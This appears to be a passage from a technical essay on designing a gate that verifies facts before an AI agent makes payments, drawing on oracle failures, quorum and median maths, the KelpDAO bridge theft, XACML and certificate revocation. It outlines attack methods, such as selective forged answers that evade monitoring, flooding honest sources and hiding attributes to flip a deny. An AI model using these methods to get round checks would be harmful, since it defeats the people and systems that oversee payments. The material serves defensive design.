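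If nobody removes the false value, a delay only postpones the damage. Bonzo's false price lasted 45 minutes and the team took 50 to pause lending, so a 20-minute delay wouldn't have been enough on that timeline. The missing money may also have alerted people, so a delay needs its own alarm, such as a message to staff whenever a new value is far from the old one.

Averages and delays also hold back true changes, and in a crash this can be very expensive for a lender. The Morpho loan described earlier, 150,000 USDC against 2 cbBTC, can illustrate how expensive. The price starts at 100,000 USDC and the contract allows liquidation when it falls below about 87,200. Suppose the price now falls by 1,000 USDC a minute and the oracle reports an average over the last 30 minutes. After t minutes of the crash, for t up to 30, the reported price is

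$$100{,}000 - \frac{1{,}000\,t^2}{60}$$

| | Current price | 30-minute average |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidation becomes possible after | 13 minutes | 28 minutes |
| True price at that moment | 87,200 USDC | 72,300 USDC |
| Value of the collateral | 174,400 USDC | 144,600 USDC |
| Debt | 150,000 USDC | 150,000 USDC |

With the average, liquidation starts when the collateral is worth about 5,400 USDC less than the debt, so the lender loses money even before paying the liquidator's bonus. Such a fall is extreme for bitcoin, but small tokens have crashed faster.

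*Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* argues that slower oracles usually force lenders to compensate by offering smaller loans against the same collateral, which makes borrowing more expensive for everyone. The paper states this as motivation and doesn't measure it. Its model uses the current price on an exchange instead, and the paper works out when manipulating that price would be profitable. A manipulator has to make a large trade and later reverse it, paying fees on both, and in the model high enough fees turn the profit into a loss. This protects a lender only if the exchange charges fees that high, and it doesn't correct a price that is wrong for another reason.

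Payments are easier to protect, because the gate can delay only the changes that would permit more. A new bank account or a higher budget can wait two days while the company tells the supplier or the finance department about it. A change that would permit less, such as a withdrawn approval or a new sanctions entry, should take effect at once. This doesn't work for a lending contract, because a false price permits something harmful whether it is too high or too low. A higher price lets people borrow more against their collateral, and a lower price lets liquidators sell it.

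### When the plausibility limit is wrong

The cap in Aave's CAPO system guarded only against a rate that was too high, and on 10 March 2026 it produced one that was too low. CAPO is a range limit that rises with time. It starts from a reference rate R, recorded at a time t_R, and allows growth at a maximum yearly rate g:

$$\text{cap} = R\left(1 + g \times \frac{t_{\text{now}} - t_R}{1\ \text{year}}\right)$$

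If the reported rate is above the cap, Aave uses the cap instead. The formula works only if R is the rate on date t_R, and in the incident the 3% limit restricted how much R could rise while t_R moved ahead.

The operator, Chaos Labs, explained in the *Post-Mortem* discussion that nobody had updated the reference for over a year. The wstETH rate normally grows by only 0.06–0.08% a week, so regular updates would have stayed far below the 3% limit. By then, the correct update was a 6.1% rise. This is the lock-out problem again, except that half of the update got through.

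The published cap of 1.1939 implies a maximum growth rate of roughly 9% a year. With that rate, the formula gives these results, against a true rate of about 1.229:

| Settings | Reference | Age of reference | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.1572 | Over a year | About 1.26 or higher |
| The intended update | 1.2282 | 7 days | About 1.230 |
| The actual update | 1.1919 | 7 days | 1.1939 |
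| The same reference with a matching date | 1.1919 | About 19 weeks | About 1.230 |

The old settings were out of date, but they only made the cap loose. Chaos Labs has since decided to calculate a matching date whenever the limit holds back the reference, as in the last row.

The reported fall of 2.85% is measured from the true rate Aave was using just before the update. That rate was about 1.229, which is the previous week's 1.2282 plus a week's growth. The fall from 1.229 to 1.1939 is 0.035, or about 2.85%. Starting from the rounded figure of 1.228 gives only 2.78%.

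This small error was enough to trigger liquidations because the borrowers had used E-Mode, an Aave setting that allows larger loans when the prices of the collateral and the debt normally move together. The $26 million is the value of the collateral that liquidators took, most of which went towards repaying the borrowers' debts. The borrowers lost about 513 ETH, according to the compensation proposal, *wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement*. That was roughly $1 million, or 4% of the collateral, and the proposal was to refund it in full.

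No person reviewed the update. Rekt's *Aave* says an automated system applied it one block after Chaos Labs' software submitted it. LlamaRisk, another of Aave's risk advisers, pointed out in its reply to the *Post-Mortem* that this was the first update the new software had sent. It also noted that comparing the new cap with the current rate would have exposed the error beforehand. Chaos Labs said it would add this check, with a margin for expected growth.

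A harder question is whether Aave should also pause liquidations when the capped rate suddenly falls. Chaos Labs was wary of this because the cap sometimes has to be below the reported rate to block a manipulated one. An active cap is therefore not always an error, but comparing it with recent rates helps distinguish the two cases. In a manipulation, the reported rate jumps above its earlier values while the cap stays near them. On 10 March, the reported rate was steady and the cap dropped almost 3% below a rate that Aave had accepted minutes before. A check against the previous hour's accepted rate could have caught the drop without weakening the protection against inflated rates.

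The incident shows the danger of letting a limit supply a replacement value. Aave used the cap as the new rate, which made the limit a source of facts, and no other test checked its output. If the cap had only flagged the reported rate as suspicious, somebody could have compared the two numbers. The incident isn't an argument for removing such limits, because Chaos Labs says CAPO had worked for about two years without a false alarm.

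The builder of the payment gate should therefore give each limit a row in the table of facts, with its source, its age and the people who can change it. For example, if the government removes thousands of old entries from the sanctions list, a minimum file length set three years ago will make the gate reject every new list and keep using the last one that was long enough, which grows more out of date each day.

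## Using several sources and handling disagreement

A false fact can be recent, plausible and validly signed. A gate with only one source has nothing to check it against, but a gate with two or three can compare them. For example, the payment gate could use three sources to check whether an account belongs to Acme: the clerk who phoned the supplier, the bank's comparison of the account number with Acme's name, and a register in which suppliers enter their own details. The gate then needs a rule for turning three answers into one decision. How well the rule works depends mostly on whether the sources can go wrong together.

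### Quorums for yes-or-no facts

A quorum is the number of sources that must agree before the gate accepts a fact. Suppose each of three sources wrongly reports "safe" for 1% of unsafe payments and wrongly reports "unsafe" for 2% of safe ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so an error by one source makes an error by another no more likely. If the gate requires two "safe" reports, it wrongly allows an unsafe payment when exactly two sources err or all three do:

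$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.03\%$$

For each possible quorum, the table gives false allows as a share of unsafe payments and false blocks as a share of safe ones. The last column drops the assumption of independence.

| "Safe" reports required | False allows | False blocks | False allows if 10% of false "safe" reports have a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, from a single source | 1% | 2% | 1% |
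| Any one of three | 3.0% | 0.0008% | 2.8% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 5.9% | 0.10% |

Two of three is the only quorum here that produces both fewer false allows and fewer false blocks than a single source. Requiring all three nearly eliminates false allows if the errors are independent, but it blocks about one in 17 safe payments.

The last column is based on the assumption that one false "safe" report in ten comes from an event that misleads all three sources at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, a fraudster who has taken over Acme's mailbox and phone line could answer the clerk's call, change the register entry and open an account in Acme's name. Such events affect 0.1% of unsafe payments (10% of 1%), and no quorum stops them. The other errors remain independent, at about 0.9% per source, and add 0.02% under the two-of-three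 rule, for a total of about 0.12%.

This small overlap quadruples false allows under the two-of-three rule and multiplies them by about a thousand when all three sources must agree. It also changes which rule looks best, because requiring all three now prevents only about a fifth of the false allows that occur under two of three, but still blocks 50 times as many safe payments. Adding sources barely helps. With five independent sources and a quorum of three, false allows would fall to 0.001%, but with the common cause they stay at 0.10%.

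These percentages describe accidental errors. An attacker chooses which sources to corrupt, so the number of sources they must corrupt matters more than the error rates. With a quorum of k out of n, an attacker has to corrupt k sources to force a false allow and n − k + 1 to force a false block. If the gate requires all three sources to approve, one corrupted source can stop every payment to Acme.

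### Medians for numbers

Sources that report a number, such as a price, seldom agree exactly, so the gate can't just count matching answers. It can instead take the median, the middle value when the reports are sorted. In Chainlink's network, as Sevim and Torres describe it, each node signs a price, one node collects the prices, and the contract publishes their median.

A median stays within the range of the honest reports as long as fewer than half the sources are corrupt. With five sources, three reports are at or above the median (counting the median itself), and three are at or below it. If only two sources are corrupt, each of those groups of three contains at least one honest report. The median therefore can't be higher than the highest honest report or lower than the lowest.

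Suppose three honest sources report bitcoin prices of $99,800, $100,000 and $100,100, and two corrupt ones both report $1 trillion. The median is $100,100, while the average is about $400 billion.

The corrupt pair has still moved the result, since the honest sources alone would have given 100,000. A shift of a tenth of a percent can be enough to liquidate a loan whose health factor is barely above 1, and in a volatile market the honest reports may be several percent apart. The proof also doesn't establish whether the honest reports are right. If every honest source reads the same wrong price, the median will be wrong too.

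### When corrupt machines have to be outvoted without a trusted counter

In these examples, the gate collects and counts the reports. Some systems have no trusted counter. Instead, several machines each keep a copy of a record, such as a list of current approvals, and must agree on its contents even if an attacker controls some of the machines. If messages can be delayed, the group needs at least 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f corrupt ones.

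The reason is that the machines can't wait for everyone. The f corrupt machines may never reply, so the others have to go ahead after n − f replies. But the missing machines may be honest and merely slow, in which case all f corrupt machines are among those that did reply. That leaves n − 2f honest replies, which have to outnumber the f false ones:

$$n - 2f > f \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \geq 3f + 1$$

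To survive one corrupt machine, the group therefore needs four. Three replies arrive and at most one of them is false.

A gate that counts the sources' reports itself faces a similar limit if it decides without hearing from every source. A median of five can tolerate two corrupt sources, but if two honest ones are unreachable, the corrupt pair is a majority of the remaining three. To keep an honest majority with c corrupt sources and s unreachable ones, the gate needs at least 2c + s + 1 sources.

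### Weighting sources by past accuracy

Quorums and medians treat all sources alike. Truth discovery, a method from database research, gives more weight to sources that have been right more often. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) also used it to detect sources that copy from one another.

For a yes-or-no fact, a source that is right with probability A gets the weight

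$$\text{weight} = \ln\frac{A}{1-A}$$

A source that is right 99% of the time has a weight of 4.6, and one that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2. If a 99% source reports that an account is Acme's and two independent 90% sources report that it isn't, the 99% source outweighs the other two, 4.6 to 4.4.

Usually nobody knows in advance how accurate each source is. The program starts by giving every source the same weight and accepts the best-supported value for each fact. It then scores each source by how often it agrees with the accepted values, adjusts the weights, and repeats until the results stop changing. This can fail when sources copy each other. If three sites repeat a fourth site's mistake, the mistake starts with four votes, and all four sites look accurate because they agree with it.

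Shared mistakes are much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct values, because two careful sources will agree on the correct value most of the time anyway. Suppose two sources are each right 90% of the time and there are 100 equally likely wrong values. If one source copies 80% of its entries from the other, a shared correct value is only 1.09 times as likely as it would be without copying, but a shared wrong value is about 800 times as likely. Two vendors that list the same mistyped account number for Acme almost certainly got it from the same place.

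Copying is harder to detect for approvals and other yes-or-no facts. They have only one wrong value, so two independent sources will often make the same mistake by chance, and the factor of 800 falls to about 8.

Truth discovery works best as an audit, where the company has thousands of old records to compare. I would not let it adjust the source weights in a live gate, because an attacker can keep a source accurate for months and then use it for one false report.

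### How independent separate sources are

Software engineers once hoped to get very reliable programs by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. This method, N-version programming, assumes that the teams make mistakes independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

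Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, every program ran on the same million random cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. The paper's statistics imply that independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some programmers misunderstood the problem in the same way. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds its numbers. Others, checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. The shared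 faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the program by the person with the most real-time experience had several of them.

In the published counts, the average program failed on about 700 cases in a million. For three programs picked at random, at least two would have failed together on about 37 cases in a million, compared with about one if their failures had been independent. Voting would therefore have reduced failures roughly 19-fold. That is worthwhile, but a builder who assumed independence would have expected a reduction of more than 600-fold.

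Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem, and the programs were short. They claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it fails. Their result matters again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, and people are experimenting with them, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes. Three programs from the same model, or three copies of a model acting as judges, are likely to share more blind spots than the students at two universities who wrote Knight and Leveson's programs.

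Testing can't confirm very low error rates, as Butler and Finelli argue for life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. The 0.0001% in the table is one false allow per million unsafe payments. To confirm it with 95% confidence, a company would need about three million unsafe payments in a row without a false allow. The company therefore has to look directly for causes of error that its sources share.

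### Matching prices

Price oracles leave a public record of what each node reported. Sevim and Torres counted how often nodes submitted exactly the same number on 10 October 2025. The share ranged from 15% for the dollar price of the token LUSD on Arbitrum (only 20 observations) to 90% for the price of wstETH in ether on Base (only 10). The dollar price of ether is a better guide because it has thousands of observations on each blockchain. For that price, the share ranged from 29% on Optimism to about 60% on Ethereum.

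Sevim and Torres suggest that nodes with many matching reports may rely on overlapping data sources. But matching reports don't prove that one node copied another. Honest nodes measuring the same thing should agree, especially when the price barely moves, as with wstETH against ether. Ethereum's ether feed also has 31 nodes, while the others have 10, so each report has more chances to match another.

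Matching values are harder to explain as coincidence in volatile feeds. When the price of ether is changing every second, two nodes that calculate it from different exchanges should seldom get exactly the same number. The most likely reason for such matches is a shared data supplier, and an error by that supplier would reach all its customers at once. A builder can investigate by asking each provider where its data comes from, or by checking whether the providers also report the same wrong prices.

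### One trade reported by several providers

On 28 July 2026, the share price of the South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix set off about $60 million in liquidations. Traders had bet on that price through a perpetual future, a contract with no end date. TradeXYZ ran the contract on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid, where traders could bet up to ten times the money they put in.

According to Galaxy Research, a single share changed hands for 1,272,000 won in the opening seconds of a pre-market session in Seoul, almost 30% below the previous close. Buyers arrived about two minutes later and the price recovered. Allium Research's *A 24/7 Equity Perp on Hyperliquid Liquidated $59M in Minutes* (2026) adds that the main exchange was still closed, so the pre-market venue was the only one open. Several data providers relayed the trade, all accurately. Galaxy Research points out that adding more oracles would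 have been the wrong fix, because a median of providers reading the same venue would still have given the price of that one trade.

TradeXYZ did use a median to decide which bets to liquidate, with three inputs:

- the price from the oracle
- the oracle price plus a moving average of how far TradeXYZ's own order book had been from it
- the middle value of the best bid, the best offer and the last trade in that order book

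Two of the three inputs use the oracle price, so one bad oracle price could corrupt a majority. The order book stayed about 9% above the imported price, but only one of the three inputs depended on it alone. The median fell by more than 18%, enough to wipe out many of the traders with the largest loans. TradeXYZ later agreed to cover losses from the anomaly.

A plausibility test would have had trouble with this price, because SK Hynix really was falling and closed the regular session down 14.65%. Counting the trades and venues behind the price would have been a better check. Until the main exchange opened, the price came from one trade on one venue, however many providers reported it. TradeXYZ now plans to give its own order book more weight, which adds a separate source, although traders on Hyperliquid can move that source themselves.

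The sanctions check in the payment gate has the same structure. Two data vendors and a direct download all carry the government's list, so they are three feeds from one source. Comparing them can expose a late, truncated or altered copy, but not a mistake by the government office.

### The KelpDAO theft

The theft from KelpDAO on 18 April 2026 shows how an attacker can defeat a check that relies on several sources by stopping the uncompromised ones from responding. KelpDAO issues a token called rsETH and runs a bridge, which lets people move the token between blockchains. When someone locks tokens on one blockchain, a contract on another releases the same number. The releasing contract can't read the first blockchain, so it relies on a verifier to confirm that the tokens are locked.

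KelpDAO's bridge used one verifier, run by LayerZero Labs. That verifier read the other blockchain through several nodes, some belonging to LayerZero Labs and some to outside providers. LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) describes what happened:

1. On 6 March, the attackers tricked a LayerZero Labs developer into downloading malicious code, which let them steal the keys to the developer's login sessions.
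2. By 18 April, they had used this access to alter the software running on two of the company's own nodes.
3. At 16:30 UTC on 18 April, they flooded the outside providers with traffic until these stopped responding. The verifier's failover, which switches to other nodes when some are down, left it relying on the two altered ones.
4. The altered nodes reported a transfer that had never happened. The verifier confirmed it, and at 17:35 the bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million.

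The verifier signed a false statement because both of its remaining sources returned the same false answer. Nobody stole its signing keys or broke the contracts. The investigators attribute the attack to North Korea.

The two altered nodes ran on separate clusters in separate regions. This would have protected them against a power cut or a crashed data centre, but one developer had access to both. When a builder is deciding whether two sources are independent, who can change each one matters at least as much as where the machines are.

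The attackers also hid the forgery from LayerZero Labs' monitoring tools by having the altered nodes give the forged answer only to the verifier and correct answers to everyone else. A monitor that sends its own queries can check only the answers it receives. To catch a node that answers selectively, the gate has to record the answers it used in its decisions, and another program has to compare them with an independent source.

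A second verifier would probably have stopped the KelpDAO theft if it had used different nodes and staff from the first. LayerZero and KelpDAO disagree about why there was only one. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, said that KelpDAO had chosen a single verifier despite recommendations to use several. According to Unchained, KelpDAO replied that a single verifier was LayerZero's documented default and that LayerZero had never specifically advised it to change.

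In May, KelpDAO added that the two companies had reviewed the setting in eight meetings over about two and a half years, and it published screenshots that appeared to show a LayerZero employee approving the setting. It also cited data showing that about 47% of LayerZero's 2,665 active application contracts relied on a single verifier, as yyctrader reported in *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*.

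LayerZero (2026) then admitted that it had "made a mistake" in letting its verifier act alone for high-value transactions. But the full incident report ten days later added that KelpDAO had originally required two verifiers and had itself cut that to one.

These accounts are compatible, since KelpDAO may have changed the setting and LayerZero's staff may have approved the change. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) found some support for both sides. LayerZero's best-practice documents recommended several verifiers, but its default reference materials included single-verifier setups. Whoever was responsible, the bridge once had the protection it needed and lost it when the setting was changed.

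LayerZero Labs no longer lets its verifier be the only one on any bridge. It also requires several independent nodes, with a mix of providers, hosting environments and locations, to agree before the verifier signs.

### Averaging a true price with a false one

The lender Nostra lost about $3.5 million in September 2026 because its price oracle, Pragma, blended a manipulated quote with a normal one. According to Rekt, an attacker created a new trading pool for Nostra's own token, NSTR, with so little money in it that a small purchase raised the quoted price from a fraction of a cent to just over $99. The data site GeckoTerminal appears to have picked up the pool, and its quote reached Pragma. Pragma already had the normal quote, which came from another source and was about eleven minutes older.

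One researcher calculated that the resulting price was about 8,306 times too high. If Pragma took a plain average, the false quote must have been about 16,600 times too high, since averaging it with a true price halves the error. The attacker borrowed the $3.5 million against tokens worth about $421. All the NSTR in circulation was worth about $550,000 that morning.

A median wouldn't have helped, because the median of two numbers is their average. Pragma offers medians (Asymmetric Research, 2026), but they need at least three sources to exclude a false value. With two, the feed can detect a conflict but can't determine which source is right, so the safe response to a conflict is to publish nothing.

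CF Benchmarks, a company that publishes crypto price indices, did that two months earlier. Its *CALCULATION FAILURE of TrueFi* (2026) reports that prices for the TrueFi token had diverged so far that every exchange in the index exceeded the limit for suspect data. CF Benchmarks excluded them all and published no price. Users of the index had no price for a while, but nobody could borrow against a false one.

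### Rules for disagreement

The most important rule is never to shrink the quorum when sources disappear. If the gate requires two of three sources to agree and two are down, it should not rely on the third alone. Relying on one source would raise the rate of accidental false allows from 0.03% to 1% in the earlier example, and an attacker who controls one source would only have to stop the other two from responding. A source that doesn't respond counts as a missing vote. Whether the gate then blocks the payment or uses an earlier value is a separate decision.

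A company that expects outages can add sources without lowering the quorum. With four sources and a quorum of two, the gate can keep working when one source is corrupt and another is silent. The corrupt source can't force a false allow by itself. Accidental false allows rise slightly, to 0.06% if the errors are independent.

The quorum should count separate origins, not machines or providers. KelpDAO's forged transfer would still have passed if any two nodes had to agree, because the two altered nodes did agree. Requiring confirmation from one internal and one outside node would have stopped it, since no outside node was available. For Acme's account, the clerk's phone call and an email from the supplier count as one origin if the phone number came from that email.

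When the fact is a number, the gate should compare the reports before combining them. If two sources differ by more than a limit set by the builder, the gate treats the fact as unresolved. With three or more sources, it can leave out one extreme report and use the rest, as long as enough remain for the quorum. The reports also need to describe about the same moment. In a fast market, two accurate prices taken eleven minutes apart can differ by several percent, so a limit that ignores the reports' ages would cause false blocks.

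When one source has the authority to decide a fact, the gate should use the highest-numbered version of the record that it can trace to that source, rather than take a majority vote. For example, if the purchasing system shows that a manager has withdrawn an approval, two caches that still show the approval as valid should not outvote that system, because they hold old copies of the same record.

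The number of sources that must agree can also depend on the size of the payment. Two of three may be enough for Acme's usual 4,200 euros, while a payment of 50,000 euros might need all three. More safe payments will then wait for a person to check them. The common-cause figures show that requiring the third source helps only if it is separate from the other two.

Disagreements are worth investigating even when the quorum settles them. OpenZeppelin passes on advice from the emergency response group SEAL 911 to treat any mismatch between nodes as a possible attack. Most mismatches will be accidents. With the error rates in the table, the sources will disagree on about 6% of safe payments. But if three sources with those error rates have agreed on a thousand payments in a row, they have probably started to use the same data.

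The quorum also needs protection. LayerZero Labs recommends requiring several people to sign any change to a bridge's verifiers. In the payment gate, the quorum belongs in the table of facts with the plausibility limits, and a change from two sources to one should need approval from someone other than the requester.

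## Choosing what the gate does when a fact is missing

The gate has no usable value for a fact when two of three sources don't respond, or when the fact is past its age limit, has an invalid signature or arrives in two conflicting versions. It still has to do something with the payment, and the builder has to decide in advance what that is.

The gate's code should record "no" and "no answer" as different results. If the purchasing system replies that it has no approval for an invoice, the gate can block the payment. If the request times out, the invoice may or may not have been approved. Programs often store both results as an empty field, so later rules can't treat them differently.

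### Five possible defaults

Suppose the purchasing system goes down at 10:00. The gate last read Acme's approval at 9:50, and the agent proposes the payment at 10:30.

The gate can fail closed, which means blocking the payment. This makes sense when the company can easily pay tomorrow but may not get the money back if it pays wrongly today. But blocking can also cause a loss. If the agent tries to cancel a scheduled payment to a fraudster, and the gate blocks the cancellation because it can't confirm some fact, the fraudster gets the money. The builder should therefore choose a default for each kind of action, not one for the whole gate. Frequent blocks also lead staff to bypass the gate, for example by paying invoices through the bank's website.

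The gate can instead fail open and allow the payment. This suits a rule such as "the invoice has the right department code", because mistakes are rare and finance can correct them at the end of the month. Failing open is dangerous if anyone who gains from the payment can interrupt the feed, because that switches the rule off.

A third option is to use the last known value, here the approval from 9:50. At the withdrawal rate assumed earlier, the chance that a manager has withdrawn it is about 1 in 6,000 by 10:30 and 1 in 500 after a full working day. This works for facts that change slowly, but the value needs a time limit, or the gate would keep using it forever if the feed never recovered. The limit should apply only to values that allow the action. If the last reading showed a withdrawn approval, the gate should keep blocking until the purchasing system reports a new one. The estimate also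 fails if the outage and the change have the same cause, for example if engineers shut the system down because an intruder was forging approvals in it.

The gate can also allow a smaller action, or one that is easier to undo. For example, it might allow invoice payments of up to 500 euros, or schedule the payment for tomorrow and cancel it if the approval turns out to have lapsed. The limit has to apply to total spending, because at 2 payments a minute, an agent restricted to 500 euros per payment can still spend 60,000 euros an hour.

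Finally, the gate can refer the decision to a person. This helps only if that person has another way to learn the fact, such as phoning the manager. A reviewer who sees only the same 9:50 reading would be signing off without any new information. The reviewer also needs enough time to check. At 2 payments a minute, a single reviewer has 30 seconds for each.

### How XACML handles a missing fact

XACML 3.0, an access-control standard from the industry body OASIS (2013), has detailed rules for handling a missing fact. It splits the gate into a decision point, which evaluates the rules, and an enforcement point, which allows or blocks the action. The decision point returns Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (no rule covers the request) or Indeterminate (it couldn't reach a decision, perhaps because a fact was missing). A newer OASIS draft keeps the same four results.

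Wherever a rule reads a fact, the rule's author sets a switch called MustBePresent, which determines what happens if the fact is missing. If the switch is on, a missing fact gives Indeterminate. If it is off, the rule receives an empty set of values, and a test such as "sanctions status is *listed*" evaluates to false.

Consider a payment policy with two rules:

1. Permit the payment if a manager's approval stands.
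2. Deny the payment if the supplier's sanctions status is *listed*.

Suppose the approval stands but the sanctions feed is down. With the switch off, rule 2 doesn't apply, rule 1 permits the payment, and the money goes out. With the switch on, rule 2 is Indeterminate, and the outcome depends on how the policy combines its rules. The table shows four of XACML's combining rules, with the switch on for both facts:

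| Combining rule | Approval stands, sanctions status missing | Approval missing, supplier not listed | Approval stands, supplier listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Deny |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Indeterminate | Permit |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Deny | Permit |
| Permit-unless-deny | Permit | Permit | Deny |

Only deny-overrides avoids a wrong Permit in all three cases. Deny-unless-permit returns Permit if there is even one Permit, so it allows payment to a supplier on the sanctions list, although its name suggests that it fails closed.

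Deny-overrides also avoids some unnecessary blocks, because XACML records what an undecided rule could have returned. Rule 2 could only have denied the payment, so its result is Indeterminate{D}, which prevents the combined result from being Permit. Suppose the company adds a third rule that permits payments under a standing contract. If the contract database is down, that rule returns Indeterminate{P}. If a manager has approved the payment and the supplier isn't listed, the combined result is still Permit, since the undecided rule could only have added another Permit.

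The enforcement point then acts on the result. A deny-biased point allows the action only on Permit, and a permit-biased point blocks it only on Deny. If the sanctions feed is down and deny-overrides is in use, a deny-biased point blocks the payment and a permit-biased point releases it. The standard is inconsistent about which behaviour it requires. Its main text allows both kinds and doesn't define how a basic enforcement point responds to Indeterminate, but its security notes require an enforcement point to deny access without an explicit Permit. A builder using an XACML product should check how its enforcement point behaves.

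When the decision point returns Indeterminate, it can name the missing facts so that the enforcement point can fetch them and resubmit the request. At that stage the gate can query the government's sanctions site directly or ask a person. OASIS also lets the decision point withhold the names for security reasons, which is sensible if the agent would see them and could change those facts.

### Hiding a fact to turn a block into an allow

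A fact can also be missing because someone withheld it. Crampton and Morisset (2011) named this attribute hiding in *PTaCL* and believed they were the first to identify it. In their example, company A lets its employees read a confidential file unless they also work for B, a direct competitor. Someone who works for both can still get access if they can leave "employer: B" out of the request.

Any rule that forbids an action when a bad fact is present has this weakness, including rule 2 of the payment policy. OASIS warns about it using the example of a rule that grants access unless the person is a credit risk. Privacy settings could hide the credit record, or its server could be unavailable "for accidental or intentional reasons". FORGE's Datalog rules can fail the same way. An agent that fills in the tool call can hide a fact by omitting an optional field.

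Requiring a fact to be present doesn't ensure that it is complete. PTaCL, Crampton and Morisset's policy language, distinguishes a missing attribute from one whose value doesn't match, so a policy can reject a request that lists no employer. But if someone who works for A and B hides only B, their request looks the same as one from a person who works only for A. XACML's MustBePresent switch has the same gap, which affects any fact that can have several values. If Acme has three owners and one is under sanctions, a feed that lists only the other two passes a presence test.

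Strict presence rules can also cause false blocks. Suppose a rule denies payments that are over 50,000 euros and go to a supplier less than a year old, and the supplier's start date is missing. A 4,200-euro payment is below the threshold whatever the date is, so under XACML's matching table the rule doesn't apply. PTaCL still reports the missing date unless the policy's author has marked it as optional.

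A person reading a long policy can easily miss some of these weaknesses. *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (Griesmayer and Morisset, 2013) describes a tool that searches a policy for a case where someone could gain access by hiding a fact, and then searches for a formal proof that the policy resists such attacks.

### Requiring dated good news

The repair is to make the rule depend on evidence that all is well. A single rule can replace the two in the payment policy:

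> Permit the payment if the purchasing system has confirmed within the last 2.5 hours that the approval stands, and the sanctions source has confirmed within the last hour that neither Acme nor any of its owners is listed.

Withholding either confirmation now blocks the payment. More generally, if each fact in a policy can only count towards approving a payment, nobody can get a payment approved by withholding one.

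The confirmation has to cover everything the gate is checking. "No match for Acme" leaves out the company's owners. A complete confirmation would be "no match for Acme or its three registered owners in version 812 of the list, checked at 9:40". The timestamp stops anyone from reusing an old clean result. However, payments stop if the source is unable to issue confirmations for too long.

### Revoked web certificates

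Web browsers have had trouble with both sides of this choice. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular web address, and a browser uses it to distinguish a bank's site from an impostor. If someone steals the matching private key, the issuer revokes the certificate. For years, many browsers asked the issuer's server whether a certificate was still good, but mostly loaded the site anyway if no answer came, because the servers were sometimes slow or unreachable and a strict browser would have cut people off from working sites.

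An attacker with a stolen key usually has to intercept the victim's traffic to use it, and can then also block the browser's revocation check. The check therefore tended to fail during attacks.

The industry has since moved towards certificates that expire sooner. The maximum lifetime of a publicly trusted certificate fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 47 in 2029. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, also offers certificates that last about six days. A certificate this short-lived is a form of dated good news. The issuer can withdraw it by declining to renew it, and an attacker can't extend its life by blocking messages. But a thief can still use a stolen key until the certificate expires.

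The timing of renewals determines how long the system can survive an outage. If a site renews a six-day certificate every three days, its issuer can be down for almost three days before visitors notice. The purchasing system could similarly issue a 2.5-hour confirmation every 15 minutes. Payments would then continue through any outage of up to 2 hours and 15 minutes. But if an approval was withdrawn and the notice didn't arrive, the gate might still honour the approval for up to 2.5 hours.

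### Microsoft Entra's resilience defaults

Entra is the Microsoft service through which many companies' employees sign in to their applications. When it is down, a backup service extends the sessions of people already signed in. Microsoft says that renewals of existing sessions make up more than 90% of Entra's authentications. The backup refuses new sessions and, according to Microsoft, anyone who hasn't signed in to the same application on the same device in the last three days.

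The backup still applies the company's access rules, but it can't look up some of the facts those rules depend on, including a person's role, group membership, country and risk level. By default it uses the values recorded when the session began. Administrators can turn off this default for a given rule, in which case the backup denies access if it can't check one of that rule's conditions.

Switching off the default setting can block people the rule doesn't cover. In Microsoft's example, a rule requires anyone with a privileged role to pass multifactor authentication, such as a password plus a code from a phone. An employee without such a role normally signs in without the extra step. During an outage, the default setting relies on the recorded role and lets this employee continue. The strict setting blocks the employee because it can't confirm that they lack a privileged role. Microsoft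 recommends applying strict rules to named individuals, because the backup can then determine whom they cover without looking up a role or group.

The default can also be wrong about someone whose role has just changed. An administrator who loses the role on Monday could keep its access through an outage on Tuesday if the backup still has the old role on record. Microsoft reduces this risk by sending the backup notices of revoked sessions through a separate channel, and the backup refuses those users. But the backup can't make fresh checks for revoked certificates, so Microsoft advises administrators to revoke the session explicitly if they can't wait for the stored result to expire. A lost notice could also leave a revoked session open, because the backup treats a session as valid unless it receives a notice.

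Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether the backup works with rules that require people to sign in again at set intervals. Microsoft says the backup extends a session even if a rule requires a new sign-in every hour, but elsewhere it lists such rules among those that don't support the backup. Administrators can't test which is correct, because Microsoft offers no way to simulate an outage.

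### Reducing the agent's authority

A gate can also respond to weaker evidence by reducing what the agent may do, as in Shajari's Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization. The agent's owner sets a ceiling, and the system calculates a current limit below it from evidence about the agent, such as test results. The evidence must be valid, meaning authentic and unexpired, and must apply to present conditions. A test of a trading agent in a calm market is still valid during a crash, but it no longer applies.

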